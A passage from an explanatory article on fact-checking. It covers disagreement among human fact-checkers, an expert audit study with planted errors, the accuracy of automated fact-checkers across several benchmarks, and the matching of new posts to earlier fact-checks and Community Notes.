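A verdict can also change because people learn more. The rapper DMX had a heart attack in April 2021, and a rumour spread that he had received a COVID-19 vaccine days earlier. Snopes rated this unproven on April 9, and PolitiFact rated it false three days later. In medicine the change can take much longer. Huang and colleagues give the example of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A 2011 study found that the drugs did not increase serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but a 2024 study with a longer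 follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The two studies measured somewhat different outcomes, so a checker would have to decide whether the newer one overturns the older one or only qualifies it.

### How misleading is too misleading?

Donald Trump once said that he had won awards for environmental protection. *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column gave this four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". PolitiFact rated it half true, because Trump had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a plan for a golf course failed. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the two organisations' widest disagreements. The ratings differed over how badly Trump had exaggerated a real award.

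Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed in a similar way over a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise in 2022. Members' salaries had not changed since 2009, so Snopes rated the claim false. PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Both organisations had the right figures, but they still had to judge how much credit to give a claim that confuses a salary with an office budget.

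Some words also carry a value judgement. Anyone can look up China's Olympic medals since the 1980s, but the medal table doesn't show how many medals make success "remarkable". Saying that a tax policy "oppresses" churches both describes and condemns it, and people who agree on every detail of the policy may still disagree about the word. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

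### Who checked the source?

Suppose a checker marks a claim as supported because a newspaper reported it. Somebody must have checked the newspaper's report, perhaps against a government document, which in turn depends on a survey or a witness that could be wrong. Philosophers call this a regress. It can go on indefinitely or run in a circle when sources cite one another, but in practice it has to stop at a source that people have agreed to trust, and they can later withdraw that trust.

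Fact-checkers shorten the chain of sources by going to primary ones, such as the text of a law instead of an article about it. This avoids mistakes that others have added, but the primary source may contain its own. Fingerprint systems have the same problem when their databases include statements about who owns a recording, because those statements also have to be checked against another source.

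The regress also affects the answer keys that researchers use to score fact-checkers. Huang and colleagues ran an AI checker on 188 claims from SciFact, and it disagreed with the official label on 29. They examined those 29 and found that in 12, including the CHEK2 sentence, the abstract SciFact supplied as evidence did not support the label.

### Claims with an official record

The best objection is that many claims do have an authoritative record. Election officials publish vote counts, legislatures publish statutes, and sports leagues publish results. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* advises journalists that hard numbers are among the easiest things to check. A transcript can be just as decisive. One interview in which Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was asked about the coronavirus would disprove the claim that he never was.

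The objection holds for a narrow claim about a record that everyone accepts. Software can check such a claim, as with the rewritten unemployment claim. According to Juneja and Mitra, many automated systems already compare claims about figures such as the inflation rate with official statistics.

Even when a public record exists, someone must decide whether it settles the claim. People claimed that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The claim referred to real tax legislation that anybody could read, but fact-checkers had to decide whether it amounted to spying. Similarly, a certified vote count establishes who won an election, but someone has to judge whether the result was a landslide.

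Records can also change. Lance Armstrong was the official winner of the 1999 Tour de France for more than a decade. In 2012, cycling's governing body stripped him of the title for doping and left the place empty. A program with an up-to-date copy of the results could easily check a claim about who won, provided somebody had decided whether "won" means finished first or holds the title.

### How often do professional fact-checkers agree?

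If evidence determined verdicts, professional fact-checkers who checked the same claim would nearly always agree. Their verdicts are difficult to compare because they often check different claims. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker.

Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. Software found a matching PolitiFact claim for 749 of the Snopes claims, and the two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

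| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "satire" and "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked before the evidence was available | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

The two organisations flatly contradicted each other only once, on the Carson claim, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agreement is high. Agreement is lower if it means giving the same rating. Excluding the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the ratings were identical in 75 percent of cases. The 59 differences of focus include the congressional pay raise, where the organisations did make different judgements.

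Markowitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in statements that Trump made as president. The *Post* and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether a statement was false or misleading, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. The correlation between their deceptiveness ratings was 0.45, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Agreement was much lower when researchers chose the material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had picked out as worth checking. They labelled each article true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. All three chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles, only two agreed on 42 percent, and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Fleiss'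 kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.38. The fact-checkers agreed less about political articles than about others.

Several differences could explain the gap. An article contains many statements, so it is harder to label than a single claim. Snopes and PolitiFact choose what to check and may avoid claims they can't settle. They can also read each other's work, as PolitiFact did when it cited Snopes's earlier article on DMX. The results from Allen and colleagues are probably a better guide to what happens when professionals must independently judge whatever a platform sends them.

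### Testing experts with planted claims

Agreement can't show who is right, so Huang and colleagues tested experts on claims whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write after searching the web and combining many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

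The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area they would judge. Each wrote six research questions, received AI-written reports answering them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contained 15 reports, which implies only five experts. The experts judged a sample of claims weighted towards those that were important or likely to be wrong.

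Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 test cases. In 120 of these, they had introduced a definite error. One altered sentence credited each of two studies to the other's authors. Another changed a rate of one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third presented one of several factors as the "primary factor". The other 23 test cases were sentences the researchers had confirmed as accurate, each making a narrow claim and citing a source. The experts knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

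Working alone, they got 60.8 percent of the planted cases right, or 87 of 143. Huang and colleagues then used a procedure that they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI agent, the challenger, judges every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current verdict, it submits its own verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor, here the human expert, compares the challenger's case with the existing one and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
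4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the answer key.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

The researchers ran three rounds of audits after the experts' initial round, with a stronger challenger each time. The experts didn't know how good the challengers were.

| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
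| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The experts did more than copy the challenger. In the first audit, the expert had been wrong and the challenger was right in 40 planted cases, and the expert accepted the correction in 32 of them. In 23 cases the expert had been right and the challenger was wrong, and the expert kept the right answer in 19. In another 16 cases both had been wrong, and all 16 stayed wrong. The procedure can't correct a mistake that the challenger shares, because the auditor sees a claim again only if there is a disagreement.

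Huang and colleagues also tried AI agents as auditors. After reviewing another agent's case, the auditing agent always scored higher than the other agent had alone. The scores were similar whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did.

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the first round took about two-thirds of the experts' effort, and later rounds took less time because there were fewer disagreements to settle.

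Because 84 percent of the planted cases were wrong, someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84 percent, higher than the experts in round 0 or round 1. The experts made 56 mistakes in round 0, and only 23 planted cases were accurate, so they must have accepted at least 33 altered claims. This is good evidence that specialists miss errors in their own fields. The later improvement is harder to interpret, because experts who simply became more suspicious would also have scored higher. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

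Planted cases can measure accuracy only where somebody already knows the correct verdict. The researchers had to choose narrow claims or insert definite errors, which excludes most claims that are ambiguous, disputed or a matter of degree. For the ordinary claims in the reports, they could measure only consistency. The experts judged these claims again about a month later, with the AI agents' arguments in front of them, and gave the same verdict 92.7 percent of the time.

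## How accurate are automated fact-checkers on current benchmarks?

In the best-known public test on real claims, the leading automated fact-checkers of 2025 and 2026 gave the right verdict about three-quarters of the time. On other benchmarks (standard test sets with known answers), scores range from under 40 percent to over 80 percent. Much of the variation comes from how much the software has to do, since some tests supply the passage that settles the claim and others supply only the claim.

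### One claim, five steps

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate the work with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". A complete system would handle it roughly like this:

1. It selects the sentence from a longer text because somebody could check it, and skips opinions such as "Acme makes lovely furniture".
2. It splits the claim into questions. Who founded Acme, where was that person born, and which country is the birthplace in?
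3. It searches for evidence. Three passages settle the matter: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.
4. It judges whether the passages it found support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons.

A search for the claim's words will probably find the passage about the founder but could easily miss the one about Alder, which shares only the word "France" with the claim. The system can't look up Alder until it finds that Acme's founder, Mira, was born there.

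A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. Suppose a hypothetical system splits 95 percent of claims correctly, finds all the necessary evidence for 80 percent of those, reads the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time and then reports the matching verdict 95 percent of the time. No step fails more than one time in five, but the system gets every step right for only 65 percent of claims (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95). Measured accuracy can be higher, because a system that finds no evidence may still guess the right verdict.

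An automated fact-checker can assess the evidence correctly and still report the wrong verdict. One claim in the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions, and the AI model acting as judge wrote that the evidence refuted the claim but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that screens the verdicts found no passage supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

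### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

The Labor Day claim comes from FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims that researchers released in 2018. People wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning, and others labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They also marked the sentences that justified each "supported" or "refuted" label. FEVER gave researchers enough examples to train and compare systems, but it avoided the hardest part of fact-checking because the evidence for most claims was certain to exist in a single well-edited source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that later collections, including SciFact, also provide clean and complete evidence.

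AVeriTeC, released in 2023, contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. Annotators recorded who made each claim and when, wrote the questions a checker would need to ask, and answered them from web pages. They chose from the usual three verdicts and a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which also covers claims that use evidence selectively. A system can search the live web, ideally only for pages older than the claim, or a stored collection of about 1,000 pages per claim. AVeriTeC covers text only. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a successor with 1,297 claims that combine text with an image.

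AVeriTeC's official score counts a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. A program checks the evidence by measuring how far the wording of the system's questions and answers overlaps with the annotators'. In June 2026, the model trained in *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave the right verdict for 70.2 percent of claims, but only 48.0 percent also passed the evidence check. Some of the correct verdicts that failed the check may have been lucky guesses. Others probably rested on good evidence that the annotators hadn't used, which the check can miss because it only matches the system's evidence against theirs.

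### The best scores on real claims

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, October 2025) reported 76.4 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, the portion with public labels. The system searches Google for pages published before the claim's recorded date, summarises the useful ones and combines the summaries. It searches again if something is missing, then gives a verdict. It uses Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, and takes little more than a minute per claim.

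The correct verdict for 61 percent of these claims is "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would score 61 percent. ClaimCheck scored 15 points higher. When given no evidence, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0 percent and the much larger GPT-4o scored 53.2 percent, both below that baseline.

A year later, the scores had barely changed. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the public guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that an AI agent can consult while it works, such as how to compare independent sources. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8 to 74.8 percent. The best version, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 76.9 percent in October 2026 on 491 of the same claims. With a margin of error of nearly four points either way, that result is indistinguishable from ClaimCheck's.

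Neither system used one of the strongest models of late 2026, so the plateau doesn't show that AI fact-checking has stopped improving. Errors in the benchmark labels may also lower scores. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 supposed errors by fact-checking systems and had two Claude models review them. Both models judged the label wrong or debatable in 38 percent of cases. They agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.55), and their judgments aren't definitive, but expert labels are fallible too, as Huang and colleagues found with planted errors. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise alone could explain a difference of less than about five points between two systems.

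### Does a good score carry over to other claims?

In a study published in August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues tested nine systems on four collections of claims. The systems ranged from simple word-counting programs to the top two entries in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest. SANCTUARY, the contest's runner-up, gave the right verdict for about 70 percent of claims in both AVeriTeC and SciFact, but for only 37 percent in ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with a store of 394,269 scientific abstracts. A program that used no evidence, only patterns in which words tend to go with which verdict, scored 60 percent on the same posts.

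The comparison shows how badly a system can fail when the language changes. A post beginning "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares few words with the scientific paper that would confirm it, so the search returns something irrelevant. But the result doesn't make the word-counting program a good fact-checker. It had trained on other ClimateCheck posts and could exploit patterns peculiar to that collection, whereas SANCTUARY's developers had built it for other material.

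Even the ranking of the two contest entries depends on the measure. AIC CTU, the winner, scored 0.536 on the official AVeriTeC measure, while SANCTUARY scored 0.220. On verdict accuracy alone, SANCTUARY led with 70.9 percent to AIC CTU's 60.6 percent.

### Checking claims against a database

Claims about official statistics should be easier for software to check, because an authoritative record exists. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. One claim, for example, names the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment. The databases average 4.6 million records each, far too many for a language model to read, so the model has to query them in SQL, a standard database language, and interpret the results.

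GPT-5 wrote the claims from correct query results, and the researchers discarded any that one of three other AI models flagged as faulty. They tested 30 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on about 1,000 claims divided equally among true, false and unanswerable. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55 percent, and the best, GPT-5 mini, scored 82.7 percent.

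GPT-5 mini's SQL queries ran successfully 93 percent of the time, so failed queries explain few of its mistakes. More often, it queried the wrong data or misinterpreted the results.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system split a claim sensibly or gave sound reasons. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests each step separately, using a framework called *FactArena*. Sixteen models from 2025 processed 400 complex claims based on Wikipedia. Four AI judges then compared the models' work in pairs at each step, and the researchers converted about 13,000 judgments into chess-style ratings.

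OpenAI's o3 ranked first overall, with a verdict accuracy of 65.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with 55.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth despite having the highest accuracy, 66.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest accuracy, at 34.7 percent.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures. The models started with only the title and short extract of Google's top result for each claim, a much more limited search than ClaimCheck's. The ranking also depends on a panel of AI judges, which agreed 75 percent of the time with five people who compared 100 of the pairs. A polished explanation can win a comparison even when its verdict is wrong, so the accuracy column may matter more to a newsroom than the overall rank.

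### Changing the evidence but not the claim

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the effects of different amounts of evidence. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, appeared in October 2026 and contains 1,913 claims from AI models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from an approved list of sources.

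The answers to 46 percent of the questions can change over time, so every label applies as of a stated date. This makes it possible to grade a checker on claims like "the gift tax exemption still exists," which may be true in one year and false in another. Telling the models the date significantly changed the scores of three of the six models tested.

The researchers tested each model on the same claims with four levels of help. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts) for the two commercial models and one smaller open model.

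| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691 |
| A longer extract containing that passage | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458 |

Given the right passage, all three models did similarly well. When they had to find the useful page among ten, the smaller model lost almost all the improvement the evidence had given it, while the commercial models lost much less. Even this search was easy, because the extracts always included the deciding passage if the annotators had found one.

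Scores also depend on which claims are counted. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 67 percent on direct answers and 77 percent on details. Details outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on details, although readers presumably care more about the answer.

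The four open models did much worse when they were also given the question and the full answer that a claim came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, marked 54 percent of claims as supported when given only the deciding passage, and 93 percent when given the surrounding answer as well. It seems to have treated the AI-written answer as evidence for the claims in it.

### The cost of checking

*VEX-Bench* measures how much work false articles create for fact-checkers, not how accurate the checkers are. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models produce misleading articles under 5,880 combinations of model, method, task and topic. An AI judge rated the articles on five scales, including how credible an article looked and how much effort it would take to check. The researchers also had an AI agent with web search check the articles.

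Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking one cost 17.86 cents, about two-thirds of it for web searches. The gap was widest for articles from Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost 169 times as much to check as to write. Many of the articles mixed real institutions with invented experts. Some claims would have required a specialist or unpublished data to check, so a longer web search wouldn't have settled them.

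Human checking costs far more than 18 cents. Niwa and colleagues paid three annotators a total of about $7.50 per claim. An automated checker that is right three-quarters of the time could therefore be useful for sorting claims before people look at them, as long as nobody treats its verdicts as final.

The tests differ most in what they hand over at the start.

| Test | What the checker receives | What it has to find or work out |
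|---|---|---|
| FEVER | A claim and Wikipedia | The relevant sentences and the verdict |
| AVeriTeC | A claim, its date and speaker, and the web or about 1,000 stored pages | What to ask, which pages answer it, and the verdict |
| ClaimDB | A claim and the one database that could settle it | The right queries, or the fact that the database has no answer |
| FactArena | A claim and a short extract from the top search result | How to split the claim, which facts matter, the verdict and the reasons |
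| JSFactCheckBench | A claim with anything from no evidence to the deciding passage | Everything at one extreme, only the verdict at the other |
| VEX-Bench | A misleading article and web search | Which statements are false, at a cost the researchers record |

### Is the search or the judgement at fault?

Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same instructions and changed only the evidence. The model was right about 55 claims with the annotators' evidence, 51 with no evidence, and only 24 with documents from a simple keyword search. Allowing it a second search raised the last figure to 30.

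Poor evidence was worse than no evidence. The researchers conclude that search is the main bottleneck, and they found that replacing retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence improved two older Llama models by 14 to 22 points across the four collections. But their keyword search was crude. Chen and colleagues' agents searched a similar store much more effectively and scored about twice as high on the full set as Opus 4.8 did on this sample. The result of 24 out of 63 suggests that irrelevant documents can hurt a capable model's performance, but it is little evidence of how well such a model would do with a good search tool.

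A better search also can't fix mistakes the system makes after it has found the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues studied these mistakes by running one small model on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder sequel, and AVeriTeC. They first gave it very small collections of evidence, in which the right passages were almost impossible to miss. One search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have marked as supported or refuted, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

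The model gave no verdict in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, the screening program overturned the model's verdict. The screening rules are meant to stop unsupported verdicts, but on AVeriTeC they lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0 percent.

When the researchers replaced the tiny stores with the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by another 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures, which used two to nine times as many model calls in the easy condition, didn't recover the loss. For this small model, both steps were weak, and using more computation on one didn't improve the other.

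### Failing to abstain, or abstaining too often

A careful fact-checker should sometimes decline to call a claim true or false, but a system can have high accuracy without ever doing so because few claims in the usual tests require it. In AVeriTeC's development set, only 7.0 percent of claims are labeled "not enough evidence" and 7.6 percent "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A program that always answers "refuted" gets 61 percent accuracy. Its macro-F1, which averages the scores for the four verdicts equally, is only 19 percent because it scores zero on the other three. Chen and colleagues' most accurate system had 76.9 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 47.7 percent. In the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either of the two rare verdicts.

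ClaimDB gives a clearer view because a third of its test claims are unanswerable. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, recognised only 11 percent of these. GPT-5 mini recognised 78 percent, so it still gave a definite verdict on more than one in five of the claims that the database couldn't settle. Qwen3-8B recognised 94 percent of the unanswerable claims, but it correctly identified only about 31 percent of the true claims and 31 percent of the false ones, mostly because it answered "not enough information" so often.

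Larger models aren't necessarily better at this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, using a fixed set of evidence and no searching. The sample included extra claims with the two rare verdicts. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) judged 186 claims correctly, while a model from the same family with 27 billion judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

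The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. Their systems still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because the models could have remembered the facts from training. But a reader who saw the verdict beside the passages would wrongly think it was based on them.

### Tests of a model's own answers

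AI companies often report scores on factuality tests such as SimpleQA and FACTS, which measure whether a model answers questions correctly. In a fact-checking benchmark, the model instead has to give a verdict on someone else's claim. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, since recalling many facts doesn't guarantee that it can weigh conflicting reports.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one stored answer. An AI grader compares the model's reply with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. People have already established the correct answers, so the grader doesn't have to. At the test's release, GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and declined only 1 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent correctly and declined 35 percent. GPT-4o therefore also gave far more wrong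 answers. These scores are now two years old, and later models have long surpassed both.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, also from 2024, gives the model a document and asks for something, such as a summary. AI judges decide whether the document supports everything in the response. They have no stored answer to compare it with, but the document is their only evidence, so a response can pass even if the document is wrong. In December 2025, a broader FACTS suite added tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 68.8 percent.

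Checking long answers requires something closer to the full fact-checking pipeline, because no stored answer could cover every true thing a model might say. The usual method splits the answer into small claims and checks each one. FActScore, an early version from 2023, did this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. *EAVer* (2026) describes a small model trained to do the splitting, searching and judging itself. In September 2026, the model reached a macro-F1 of about 73 and 74 percent on two tests of long answers. Without search or this training, the same model marked almost every claim as supported. Training cut its rate of wrongly marking claims as supported from 89 to 42 percent on one of the tests, a large improvement that still leaves many errors undetected.

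### When the verdict is already online

AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, so a system with unrestricted web search can find the verdicts, much as programs did with MultiFC. Putta and colleagues tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search, which they couldn't limit by date. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent but often retrieved the articles the labels came from. Their own system's date limit guards against this, as long as the recorded dates are right.

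Limiting searches by date doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 51 of its 63 claims without any evidence. It may have known the underlying facts or absorbed the published verdicts, and we can't tell from the score which it was. The same doubt applies to any recent model on this benchmark, including one that searches, because it may recognise a claim before reading any pages. FactArena's results hint at the same problem. All 16 models gave the right verdict on 85 of the original claims, but when one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was used to reverse the meaning of those claims, average accuracy fell from 100 to 68 percent. Familiarity with the originals could explain part of the drop, though the reversed sentences may also be more awkward or ambiguous.

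Researchers reduce or check for leakage in several ways. Chen and colleagues also tested their system on 199 claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended, using only evidence from before each claim appeared. Niwa and colleagues took their claims from AI-written answers, which had no published verdicts, and excluded two fact-checking sites from the evidence. Theologitis and colleagues checked for leakage by testing GPT-5 mini without the database. Its accuracy fell from 82.7 to 36.7 percent, close to chance, so the higher score can't have come from memory.

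These precautions give a fairer test of whether a system can check a new claim. In practice, though, a fact-checker who finds a reliable earlier article on the same claim has no reason to ignore it.

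## Does fact-checking become matching once a claim has been checked before?

Fact-checking a repeated claim is only partly a matching task. Once somebody has published a fact-check, software can look for new posts that repeat the claim and attach the old verdict to them. This is called claim matching, and it can save a fact-checker hours of repeated work. But people can restate a claim in completely different words, or change what it means by changing one word, so a person or program still has to decide whether the old verdict fits the new sentence.

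### Finding the earlier fact-check

Most systems use an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. Training teaches it to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |u| is the length of u. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If a new post has the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and a stored fact-check has (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), their cosine is 0.99. A fact-check on another subject, with the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), scores 0.49 against the same post.

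A complete system works in three steps:

1. It computes vectors for all the stored fact-checks in advance, and a vector for each new post as it arrives.
2. It retrieves the nearest fact-checks. Often a slower model, called a reranker, then compares the post with each of them and improves the order.
3. A person or a language model decides whether any of the old verdicts applies.

The third step matters because sentences can be close in wording and meaning but differ in truth:

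- "US unemployment fell between December 2024 and December 2025."
- "US unemployment fell between December 2025 and October 2026."

The official rate rose during 2025 and had fallen back by October 2026, so the 2025 claim is false and the 2026 claim is true. An embedding model would probably place the two claims very close together, and a program that copied the verdict from the nearest checked claim would label the 2026 claim false.

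Negation causes subtler trouble. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) changes the claim "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Most readers would take the new sentence to mean that Covid is less deadly than flu, which is also false. Adding "It is not true that" to the front of the new sentence makes it true. A single article on Covid's death rate would settle all three sentences, so a search should find it each time, but its verdict of "false" fits only the first two.

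### How good is the search?

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 31 teams built systems to search for earlier fact-checks. For each social media post, a system returned ten fact-checked claims, and it succeeded if at least one was relevant. The winner succeeded for 96.0 percent of posts on average across ten languages, compared with 81.2 percent for a standard keyword search. When the post and the fact-check could be in different languages, the winner's rate was 85.9 percent and the keyword search's was 60.3 percent.

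Some of the matches were far from obvious. For example, a German post arguing that people who vote accept foreign administration under an "occupier statute" matched the fact-checked claim "Germany is an occupied country".

These results are impressive, but the contest made the task easier than it would be on a real platform. The organisers had collected the posts through links in fact-checking articles and warnings on Facebook and Instagram, so every post had a match. No system had to report that nobody had checked a claim, which is the correct answer for most of what people post. A system also succeeded if the right claim was anywhere in its list of ten, so a person would still have to read the list to find it.

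Rejecting irrelevant fact-checks is a separate skill. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) measured how often language models did this correctly across 20 language pairs. The small model Qwen3 8B succeeded 76 percent of the time with a basic instruction and 93 percent when it reasoned step by step. At the higher rate, it would still wrongly keep an average of 0.7 fact-checks from a search that returned ten irrelevant ones.

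People also alter claims as they pass them on. Magomere and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite claims with typing errors, negations, different names and other changes, and measured how far the right fact-check fell in the search results. When only one fact-check is relevant, the score is 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On one set of tweets, writing the claim in capitals lowered one older embedding model's score by 0.35, because the model treats "apple" and "Apple" as different words. A single negation lowered another model's score by 0.27, and a reranker recovered only some of the loss.

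NV-Embed-v2, a larger model, lost less than one point to either change. But its score fell from about 0.97 on the original tweets to 0.64 on a separate collection that Magomere and colleagues obtained from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers. The claims in that collection were longer, covered different topics and came from another period and platform. So a system that matches edited versions of familiar claims well may still do poorly on unfamiliar material.

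### Does the old verdict apply?

The clearest evidence on this step comes from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X already copies some notes to other posts with the same image or video, a form of item matching that fingerprints make possible. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tried to do the same for claims in text by attaching notes from X to posts on Bluesky, a rival network.

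The researchers took 340 claims from one week in May 2026 and searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts from that week and the next. Human annotators found 906 posts to which at least one note applied. The search steps kept a suitable note among the top three candidates for 897 of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that made the final decision, accepted a suitable note for only 635, or 70.1 percent of the 906. The final step therefore accounted for 262 of the 271 missed posts. The search results somewhat overstate how well the search steps work, because the researchers had used similar search methods to find the 906 posts.

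A less cautious model would have missed fewer true matches but made more false ones. The researchers compared three models on 300 pairs of notes and posts, half of them true matches.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 64.7% |

Arora and colleagues chose Sol because they thought attaching a wrong note was worse than missing a right one. When they ran the whole system on 1.8 million other posts, its precision was only 72.6 percent. True matches are much rarer in a live stream than in a test where they make up half the pairs.

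Some errors came from missing context. One post said, "That guy is only sorry because he got caught." Nothing in the post identified "that guy", but the model took a celebrity's name from a note about his or her apology and matched the post to it. Other errors came from ignoring when a claim applied. A note correcting a claim that a country had reached 55°C today doesn't refute a forecast of 55°C for tomorrow. Notes also go out of date when a policy changes or a court rules, and volunteers don't revise them.

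People find these decisions hard too. Two annotators independently judged 186 of the system's matches and agreed on 74 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. About a quarter of their disagreements came from misreading the post. Slightly more were over whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed an opinion.

Running the system would cost about $151 per million posts, and $149 of that would pay for Sol's final judgements.

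### Live television and Facebook

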